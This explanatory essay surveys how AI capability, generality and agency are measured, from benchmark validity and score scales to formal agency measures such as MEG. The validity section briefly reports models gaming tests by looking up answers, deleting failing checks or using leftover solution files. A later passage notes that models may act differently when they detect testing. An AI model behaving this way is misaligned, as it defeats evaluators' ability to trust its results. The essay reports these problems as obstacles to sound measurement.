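# How capability, generality and agency are measured in AI systems

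## What a measure of AI progress has to do

Measures of AI progress are numbers or rankings that let people compare what current and earlier AI systems can do. Most are based on tests in which researchers give each system a set of problems, score its answers, and plot the scores against the systems' release dates. Forecasters extend these plots into the future, companies cite them at product launches, and governments that want to regulate only the most powerful systems need a way to identify them. The field has no agreed unit of measurement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

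### Four qualities that come apart

People who ask how advanced an AI system is may mean any of four qualities. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Generality is how evenly it succeeds across different kinds of task, up to the difficulty it can reach. Agency is its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval.

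A chess program on a phone can beat almost everyone at chess but cannot write a shopping list, so it is capable but narrow. A simple voice assistant is broad but weak. It can set timers, read out the weather and convert ounces to grams, but it fails at any of these once the request gets complicated. A thermostat can do very little, yet it has a good deal of autonomy because it runs the boiler all winter without supervision. A route planner works toward a destination and revises the plan after every wrong turn, but it has little autonomy because the driver makes each move.

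*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the Go program AlphaGo low on generality, because it plays only Go, and the early chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 relatively high. The phrase "up to the difficulty it can reach" matters because a system that fails the hard tasks of every kind is weak rather than narrow. A formula based on task difficulty can make that distinction exact.

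Agency is the most contested of the four words. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people do when they discuss human behaviour. The loosest definitions require only minimal agency, so a thermostat qualifies, and some critics reject agency as a measure for that reason. Writers also blur the distinction between agency and autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two words almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary, though it says they are not synonyms. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats agency as a continuum and lists autonomy, meaning operation without direct human intervention, as one of agency's four characteristics. The distinction matters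 because a company can raise a system's autonomy by removing an approval step, without changing the model, so a chart of "rising agency" might reflect better systems or only looser supervision.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and human baselines

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

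A test score always reflects both the model and its harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare attributing the whole score to the model with concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings private, its parts may be hard to separate, and people don't use the bare model.

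Whether every model should get the same harness depends partly on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always grading every model the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about that model. Evaluators can therefore defensibly compare systems under identical conditions or with each at its best, and the two comparisons can rank the same systems differently.

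Readers need a human baseline, the scores or times of people on the same tasks, to judge whether a score of 10% is poor or excellent. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the machine, including the same instructions, answer format and tools. Other baselines use specialists. The same score can beat the typical adult's and fall below the typical specialist's, so a claim of "human-level" performance is incomplete unless it specifies which people were tested, what tools they had and how much time they were given.

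### The six tests

A measure of AI progress faces six tests:

1. Does it measure what it names?
2. Does it separate today's systems?
3. Does it have room above them?
4. Are its steps comparable, so that equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability?
5. Can one compare results from different years?
6. Does it predict anything outside itself?

Few uses require all six. Someone who claims that progress has sped up needs comparable steps and a long record, but a buyer choosing between two products does not.

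### Measuring what the name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Psychologists needed it because they cannot directly check a trait such as personality. The paper applies the idea to AI, arguing that a benchmark serves only to estimate a capability and that policymakers care little about the score on any particular maths test.

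Validity can fail in several ways. GSM8K problems demand reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. A benchmark's questions can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on the benchmark would not predict performance on larger numbers. Greg Burnham, a writer on AI benchmarks, argues in a passage quoted in Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* that academic tests are informative about people because people's test results correlate with their practical performance, and that the same correlation can't be assumed in machines. Models also take shortcuts that don't use the skill being tested. The International Network's examples include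 searching for the answers online, removing the checks that a program fails, and finding a solution file left in the test environment.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its figures describe academic practice better than they describe the tests in today's product announcements.

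Contamination is a threat to validity specific to machines that learn from enormous collections of text. It happens when test items leak into the training data, so that a model can recall an answer it should have worked out. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. Partial answers and closely related material can contaminate a test even without an exact copy. Models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, which points to contamination. Even without a leak, developers can gradually fit their methods to a popular benchmark by keeping whatever techniques raise its score.

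The main defence is to keep questions secret. Designers can also use a program to generate new questions, or put a distinctive string of characters in the files so that the files can be found by searching training data. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

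### Separation and headroom

A test separates two systems when the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. If a system answers half the questions on a 100-question test correctly, and those questions are a random sample of the ones the designer might have asked, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A four-point lead on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one system is better. Adding questions reduces the error, and so does repeating the test, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

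A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100%, since some questions have wrong answer keys. Scores near the bottom of the scale can also fail to separate systems. Blind guessing earns 20% on a test with five options per question, and a score of zero on a very hard test seldom means complete inability. A benchmark also needs headroom, because one that ranks this year's systems clearly may have only a few points left for next year's. If scores then flatten, the cause may be the test rather than a slowdown in progress.

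### What a percentage score leaves out

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. The title refers to the vertical axis of charts of AI progress. A percentage score is a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, since 20% is double 10%, but not for ability. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4.

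A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Two tests each have 100 questions across five levels of difficulty. Test A has 20 questions at each level, while Test B has 60 at the middle level and 10 at each of the others. One system masters exactly one more level each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on test A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
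| Score on test B | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Test A shows steady progress, while test B shows a breakthrough in the third year and then a slump, even though both measure the same system over the same period. Test A's steadier results don't make it the better measure, because the example simply assumes that the five levels are equal steps.

In symbols, let *c* be capability and *s* = *f*(*c*) the score, where *f* rises with *c* but has an unknown shape. The order survives, since a higher *s* means a higher *c*. Acceleration does not:

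d²*s*/d*t*² = *f*′(*c*) · d²*c*/d*t*² + *f*″(*c*) · (d*c*/d*t*)²

If capability grows at a constant rate, the first term is zero, but the second can still make scores speed up or slow down. To infer a speed-up in capability from a speed-up in scores, one has to know *f*″, which nobody knows for an ordinary collection of test questions.

Vaintrob takes much the same view of what she calls "grab-bag" benchmarks, which she thinks can roughly rank models and mark milestones but cannot show that a field is halfway to any goal. She says she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but her argument is logical and does not depend on her data. She is less concerned about measures with natural units, such as the time a task takes or the profit an agent earns. Lewis is more wary of these. A stopwatch measures a footballer's sprint on a ratio scale, but footballing ability is not proportional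 to sprinting speed. He argues that a claim about size must hold across two steps, from the reading to the thing measured and from there to what people care about, and that natural units justify only the first step.

Both steps nearly hold for chess ratings. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has roughly a 64% chance of winning whether the opponent's rating is 200 or 3000, and being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win. Few other skills work that way. Temperature is a more hopeful precedent. Mercury and alcohol do not expand in perfect proportion to heat, so early thermometers disagreed, and physicists reached a proper scale by correcting theory and instruments against each other over a long time. They could use the freezing and boiling of water as fixed points, but Lewis notes that AI has very few equivalents.

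### Comparing years, and predicting the world

Measuring a trend requires the same test, run in the same way, at the start and the end. Over several years, the questions may be corrected, the grader may be replaced, and the harness may be changed to allow more attempts or computing time. Results can also depend on which company hosts a model, because providers sometimes serve nominally the same model with different capabilities. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to number each version of a test and to record the model version, provider and settings behind each result. Even with these records, a test that stays fixed will saturate and leak, while replacing it breaks the series. Designers also choose new questions that distinguish between current models, so changes in the models affect the test used to measure them.

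Finally, a score should predict something beyond more scores of the same kind. A correlation between two sets of similar maths questions shows mainly that the sets are similar. A coding score that forecasts how much working code a system will produce inside a company would be better evidence. Evaluators say a test has external validity when its results carry over to real conditions. One obstacle is that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests that it is being tested, even if it never mentions the test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a battery of mental tests, likewise insist that anyone deploying a system in a particular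 setting must also try it on the actual work.

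## The argument that agency is too common to measure progress

Companies now sell many AI products as "agents" but don't agree on what the word means. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares several definitions. The AI developer Anthropic uses the word only for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools, while the software company LangChain applies it to any system that uses a language model to decide which steps an application runs. Bent also notes that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

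Even if everyone adopted the same definition, there would still be a case against using agency to measure progress:

1. A measure of progress must separate AI systems from one another and rank them higher as they improve.
2. On minimal definitions of agency, very simple systems such as thermostats already count as agents.
3. Stricter definitions can exclude thermostats, but only with the help of choices that the observer makes.
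4. Therefore, the presence of agency in a system says little about how far AI has progressed.

Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the claims about thermostats and observers.

### How little it takes to be an agent

Philosophers have traditionally defined agency fairly strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception that ties agency to intentional action, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem able to have genuine agency.

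AI researchers often require much less of an agent. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, defines an agent as anything one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. The textbook sorts agents into five kinds, which Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) summarise in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. The simplest are "simple reflex agents", which apply fixed rules to what they sense at that moment. A thermostat is the usual example, because its only rule is to turn on the heat when the temperature falls below a set point.

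Such a system can even be fully rational. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. Suppose it earns a point for each clean square at each moment, and clean squares stay clean. The textbook claims that no agent could then expect to score higher, which makes the vacuum cleaner rational. If it also loses a point for each move, however, it does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean.

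Russell and Norvig meant their definition of an agent to be a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They note that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

Some physicists attribute agency to even simpler systems. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) defines an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling. A single electron could therefore qualify in principle, if it sorted its interactions by position and spin and the result shaped what it did next. The paper acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. It doesn't discuss thermostats, but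 a device that sorts temperatures into "too cold" and "warm enough" and acts on the difference would presumably qualify. The definition excludes some things, including a particle with no parts, and is stricter than that of the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who counts any interacting physical system as an agent.

Biologists have broadened the term "agent" in a different way. Adlam and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Michael Levin that even a memory can be an agent, since a traumatic memory preserves itself in the brain despite a person's efforts to suppress it.

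Some minimal definitions of agency exclude the thermostat. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires a system to define its own individuality, to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and to regulate that activity according to its own norms. In the paper's examples, a gas in a container fails the first condition because the container sets its limits. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but it fails the second condition because the mother is the one acting. Tremors from Parkinson's disease originate in the person who has them, but they fail the third condition because they don't follow any norm. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and would die if it failed to reach food.

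A thermostat would presumably fail these conditions, since a manufacturer decided what its parts were and a householder chose the temperature. The second premise is therefore true of some minimal definitions and false of others. But these conditions don't help track progress in AI, because a bacterium meets them and today's most powerful AI models probably don't, since engineers supply both their boundaries and their goals. Something non-living could meet the conditions, but it would have to sustain itself through its own activity. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on self-maintenance, tracing it from protocells to human autonomy.

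### What an observer has to decide

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered a rock rolling down a hill and a thermostat controlling the temperature of a room. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can tell whether either has agency without first choosing a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments about what to count. The paper starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but separates having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it, which makes four conditions. It argues that an observer has to make a choice about each.

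The observer must first decide where the system ends. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Software has the same problem. If a learning program uses a neural network, one engineer might count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, while another counts only the last few layers. This choice can change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best.

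The system must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Researchers can make this test more precise with a causal model, which shows how variables influence one another. But whether the model contains an agent depends on which plausible set of variables they include. For the thermostat, they could attribute the heating to the switch, the cold air or the householder who set the dial.

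Goals are harder still, because an observer can attribute one to anything that has outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of doing so. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of appearing to be a rock.

A result from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer goals from behaviour, makes the difficulty exact. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action *a* in each situation *s*. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

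*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = E[ *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ], starting from *s*₀ = *s*

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. If the reward function *R* is zero everywhere, every policy has a value of zero, so all policies are optimal. A reward function of zero is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues credit this result to papers by Russell in 1998 and by Ng and Russell in 2000.

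Zero reward is an uninteresting goal, and researchers rule it out by adding a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simpler explanations. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. For example, turning the dial would expose the broken thermostat because its output wouldn't change. But the observer would still have to decide which responses count as pursuing a goal and which are just physics.

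The last choice is what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that its output depends on its input, but it always responds to the same input in the same way. The sphex wasp, an example in *Intelligent Agents*, adapts only in this limited sense. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, then goes in to check inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp comes out, drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times. It responds to the caterpillar's new position but doesn't change its plan when the plan fails. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* excludes thermostats on similar grounds, since they can't adjust when the link between their actions and the outcomes changes. An observer who counted any change in output as adaptation would have no such reason to exclude them.

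Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. The zero-reward result is a matter of arithmetic, but the argument about boundaries is weaker because it doesn't quite meet Barandiaran and colleagues' position. Abel and colleagues require only that there be a boundary, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to define *its own* boundary. They chose this condition to remove the need for an observer. If every individual needs an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, they argue, that observer needs another observer, and so on forever. A cell stops the regress by building its own membrane.

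This reply works for cells but not for software. People decide whether "the system" is a language model, the model with its harness, or a dozen copies working together, and nothing in the model determines which is correct. For AI, then, the third premise looks right about boundaries as well as goals. Some choices are still better than others, though. Dennett himself suggested treating something as an agent when doing so helps us understand it, and by that standard there is a better case for attributing goals to a chess program than to a rock.

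### Attempts to take the observer out

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, and so not an objective feature of anything. This is a drawback of the view but doesn't refute it. As an alternative, they examine the mechanism inside a system instead of its behaviour, because behaviour can mislead. For example, the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards.

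They sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input *I* into a response *R*, with some random noise ε:

- Class I systems react without memory. The response is the input multiplied by a gain that doesn't depend on the input: *R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*).
- Class II systems have internal states, so the past can affect their response, but they follow a fixed rule *T*: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*).
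- Class III systems change the rule as they go. The response is *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ, and the next rule depends on the current rule and response: *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ).

Only Class III systems can have agency on this account, but a Class III system might not be an agent.

Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers commonly use both names for a device that switches fully on or fully off. The difference might be memory. If a thermostat turns on at 19° and off at 21°, its state at 20° depends on what happened earlier. But even a thermostat that switches on and off at the same temperature fits Class I badly, because in Class I one can work back from the response to the input, apart from the noise. If the heating is on, the room could be at 12° or 18°. Kagan and colleagues also list thresholding among the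 things a Class II rule can do. The thermostat in their simulation fits Class I only because it switches on a regular cycle, whatever the input is.

The line between Class II and Class III is also less firm than it looks. The main examples are two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has already received. The ordinary version is in Class II, while the adaptive version, in Class III, also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its past activity. In simulations with a regular, repeating input, a plot of the ordinary memristor's current against its voltage retraces the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually drifts.

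Yet both devices contain quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. In the ordinary memristor, the current is the voltage divided by the resistance, and the resistance depends on an internal variable η. The rate of change of η depends only on η and on the current, which is the device's response. The device's output therefore updates the rule that produces it, just as in the equation for Class III. Kagan and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the form and parameters of the ordinary memristor's rule stay fixed. Their reply works only if η counts as a state while the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline count as parts of the rule. Anyone who counted all three as states would put both devices in Class II. The classification therefore still depends partly on the observer, and Abel and colleagues say much the same about adaptation in general.

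The same question arises for language models. Kagan and colleagues don't classify them, but a model whose weights are frozen after training applies one fixed rule to whatever text it receives, which suggests Class II. But during a conversation, its earlier answers become part of its input and change how it responds to the next message. If the conversation so far counts as part of the rule, the model moves up to Class III. Kagan and colleagues place recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, in Class III. With frozen weights, these networks would also combine a fixed rule with a changing state.

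On either reading, the classes don't track capability. On the more natural one, a single electrical component that tunes its own sensitivity ranks above a language model that can write working software, even though the component's designers say it does no learning. Class III is also the highest class, yet it includes both that component and the human brain. Kagan and colleagues allow for further layers of adaptation within it but don't turn them into a scale. They were looking for a precondition of agency and deliberately set performance aside, so none of this counts against their aim.

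Adlam and colleagues take almost the opposite approach and require deliberation. Their agent must build a model of the world, use it to predict the outcomes of each available action, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. In their example, someone is deciding whether to walk to campus when there is an 80% chance of rain. Exercise is worth 5 and getting wet is worth −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if that has a higher expected utility.

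Requiring this kind of deliberation excludes thermostats for a reason that seems to matter, and deliberation is also somewhat connected to capability. Adlam and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system that can carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect contain an accurate predictive model of them. A system could avoid deliberation by looking up the right action for every input in a table, but they argue that no such table is feasible in a complex environment.

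Highly capable systems may need world models, but a system with a world model needn't be highly capable. A route planner has a map, compares the possible routes and picks the best one, so it comes close to meeting all three conditions even though it can't do anything else. Even a demanding definition of agency can include fairly ordinary software. Adlam and colleagues chose their definition to find out whether human-style deliberation could occur in a purely quantum system, and they say that there may be no single correct notion of agency.

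### Where the argument succeeds and where it fails

The argument succeeds against agency as a yes-or-no criterion. Loose definitions count nearly everything as an agent, and strict ones include or exclude systems for reasons that have little to do with how much they can do. Under Bent's minimum requirements, for example, an agent must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of the world between interactions. These requirements are sensible if the aim is to use the word consistently, but a warehouse robot that replans its route around obstacles would seem to meet them, whereas a chatbot that solved a hard mathematical problem in one reply and kept no record of it would not.

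The table below compares the six accounts on three cases. "Probably" and "probably not" mark answers inferred from the authors' stated conditions, for cases the authors don't settle.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chatbot that answers single questions and keeps no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intelligent Agents* | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Barzegar and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Probably |
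| Barandiaran and colleagues | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Kagan and colleagues (necessary condition only) | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Adlam and colleagues | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Bent | No | Outside its scope | No |

The chatbot could be far more capable than most software, but none of the four stricter accounts clearly admits it.

The argument as stated fails if agency is a matter of degree, because a common property can still be measured. Every brick and planet has mass, and mass is among the best-measured quantities in science. If thermostats had a tiny amount of agency and modern AI systems had a great deal, thermostats would sit near the bottom of the scale. Several of the accounts above treat agency as a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* places systems on a spectrum, and Barzegar and colleagues hold that a more complex model makes a more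 complex agent.

Agency can still be a useful measure of progress even if it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves at one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the track, and physicists can measure either speed because they say which frame they are using. People who compare AI systems could do the same by publishing their choice of boundary, goal and kind of adaptation. Benchmarks depend on choices too, since someone has to pick the tasks and the harness. If the need to choose ruled out agency as a measure of progress, it would rule out every other measure of AI progress too.

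The lack of an agreed scale that rises with capability would rule out agency as a graded measure. Barzegar and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of an agent's model by counting its elements and then the relations between them, but the count depends on how one describes the system. On their account, an atom can be an agent when regarded as a collection of particles but not when regarded as a single unit. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another by a known rule, but nobody has such a rule for agency. A higher count also would not guarantee greater ability. A traffic controller with a model of a million cars might only change the lights, while a chess program with a much smaller model could beat every human player.

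Orseau and colleagues, among others, have proposed numerical measures of agency. The argument would fail if researchers agreed to use such a measure and its values rose as systems became able to do harder things, even if thermostats also had scores.

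## Attempts to measure degrees of agency and autonomy

Researchers have proposed formulas that compute a degree of agency from a system's behaviour, and rating schemes that rely on human judgement. None yet produces a score that is low for thermostats and rises with the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, and two of the formulas can give a thermostat the top score.

### Agents and devices

Dennett's advice was to treat something as an agent when doing so helps us understand it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this advice into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two explanations of them. Either the system is a "device", which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or it is an "agent", which chooses outputs that serve a goal. The calculation has three steps:

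1. List the possible devices and give each device *d* a weight *w*<sub>d</sub>, so that the weights add up to 1. If the system is a device, the probability of outputs *y* given inputs *x* is a weighted average: *M*<sub>device</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>d</sub> *d*(*y* | *x*).
2. List the possible goals and weight them in the same way. For each goal *u*, work out the best actions, and assume that an agent takes one of them except when it makes a mistake. Averaging over possible error rates gives a probability π<sub>u</sub>(*y* | *x*), and averaging over goals gives *M*<sub>agent</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>u</sub> π<sub>u</sub>(*y* | *x*).
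3. Apply Bayes' rule, treating agents and devices as equally likely beforehand: P(agent) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>).

Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.001 if the system is a device and 0.004 if it is an agent. Both numbers are small because any particular sequence of actions is unlikely, but only their ratio affects the result. If the observer initially considers a device and an agent equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.001) = 0.8. An observer who initially thought that one system in ten is an agent would get 0.31.

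On this approach, a thermostat is a borderline case. The mechanical rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature", so neither explanation has much advantage. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks Go moves without searching ahead, is also purely reactive. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal takes a few words to state. The comparison is informal, but it ranks the thermostat below the policy network, as a useful scale should.

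Orseau and colleagues ran their calculations in a small grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent could have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

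The table shows how badly each explanation fitted the triangle's path. Misfit is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower value means a better fit.

| Triangle's behaviour | Device misfit | Agent misfit | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
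| Wanders to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals in that case. With fixed goals, the agent misfit was 92.14, worse than the device misfit.

The results sort the paths sensibly, but the probability reflects the strength of the evidence for an agent rather than the degree of agency. The odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to its balloon and nearly 100,000 to 1 for the wanderer, which took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The wanderer navigated worse but got higher odds because its longer and harder journey left more evidence. The probability also leaves little room to distinguish between capable agents, since a club-level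 Go program and a world champion would both score close to 1.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. A common rule gives more weight to devices with shorter programs. But a single program can take any goal and compute the best actions, so any agent can also be described as a device, though the description is somewhat longer. This puts a fixed limit on the evidence that something is an agent, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs that take a long time to run largely removes this problem. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer still depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, so their measure is still frame-dependent.

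### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random, and its value can exceed 1.

To compute it, one first expresses the goal as a utility function *U*. For every level of success that is possible, one then finds the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This produces a family of policies that range from hopeless to perfect, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. MEG is the score of whichever member of the family best predicts the system's actual policy π:

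MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( ln π′(*D* | *I*<sub>D</sub>) − ln(1/*n*<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the family, *D* ranges over the system's decisions, *I*<sub>D</sub> is the information available at decision *D*, and *n*<sub>D</sub> is the number of options at *D*.

Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best predictor is a policy that also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. One that always ran toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because the basic formula treats avoiding a goal as just as purposeful as pursuing it.

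MEG gives a score of zero to the reward function that is zero everywhere. Any behaviour is consistent with this function, so it gives no reason to expect one action over another and predicts behaviour no better than chance. A system also can't score above zero for a goal it has no way to affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind can push a simulated agent over a cliff on its way to a goal. The agent's MEG score with respect to the game's own reward was 2.4 when the agent departed from its best policy 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50%, and close to zero at 90%. In a separate test, a perfect policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four squares. MEG therefore responds to one kind of difficulty, the size of the target, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

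However, MEG can score a thermostat higher than a Go player. A thermostat that always chose correctly between "on" and "off" would score 0.69 per decision, the maximum possible for a two-way choice. A Go player has 361 points to choose from on its first move, so it could score up to ln 361, or about 5.9. But a heater with 361 settings that always picked the right one would score just as high, even if it only had to read a thermometer to do so. Scores also add up over decisions. A thermostat that made 10,000 correct choices over a winter would score about 6,900, while a Go player couldn't exceed 1,200 in a game of 200 moves. Dividing each score by its maximum wouldn't help, because the thermostat would then score 100%.

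A MEG score also depends on which variables are chosen. Given a flexible enough set of possible goals, any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. The evaluator has to choose some effect in the world instead, and the score may be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing a different one. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for large problems.

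### How far models use the abilities they have

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to isolate the second cause. They compare a model's actual performance with that of random actions and with the best performance its abilities would allow:

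GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full use</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

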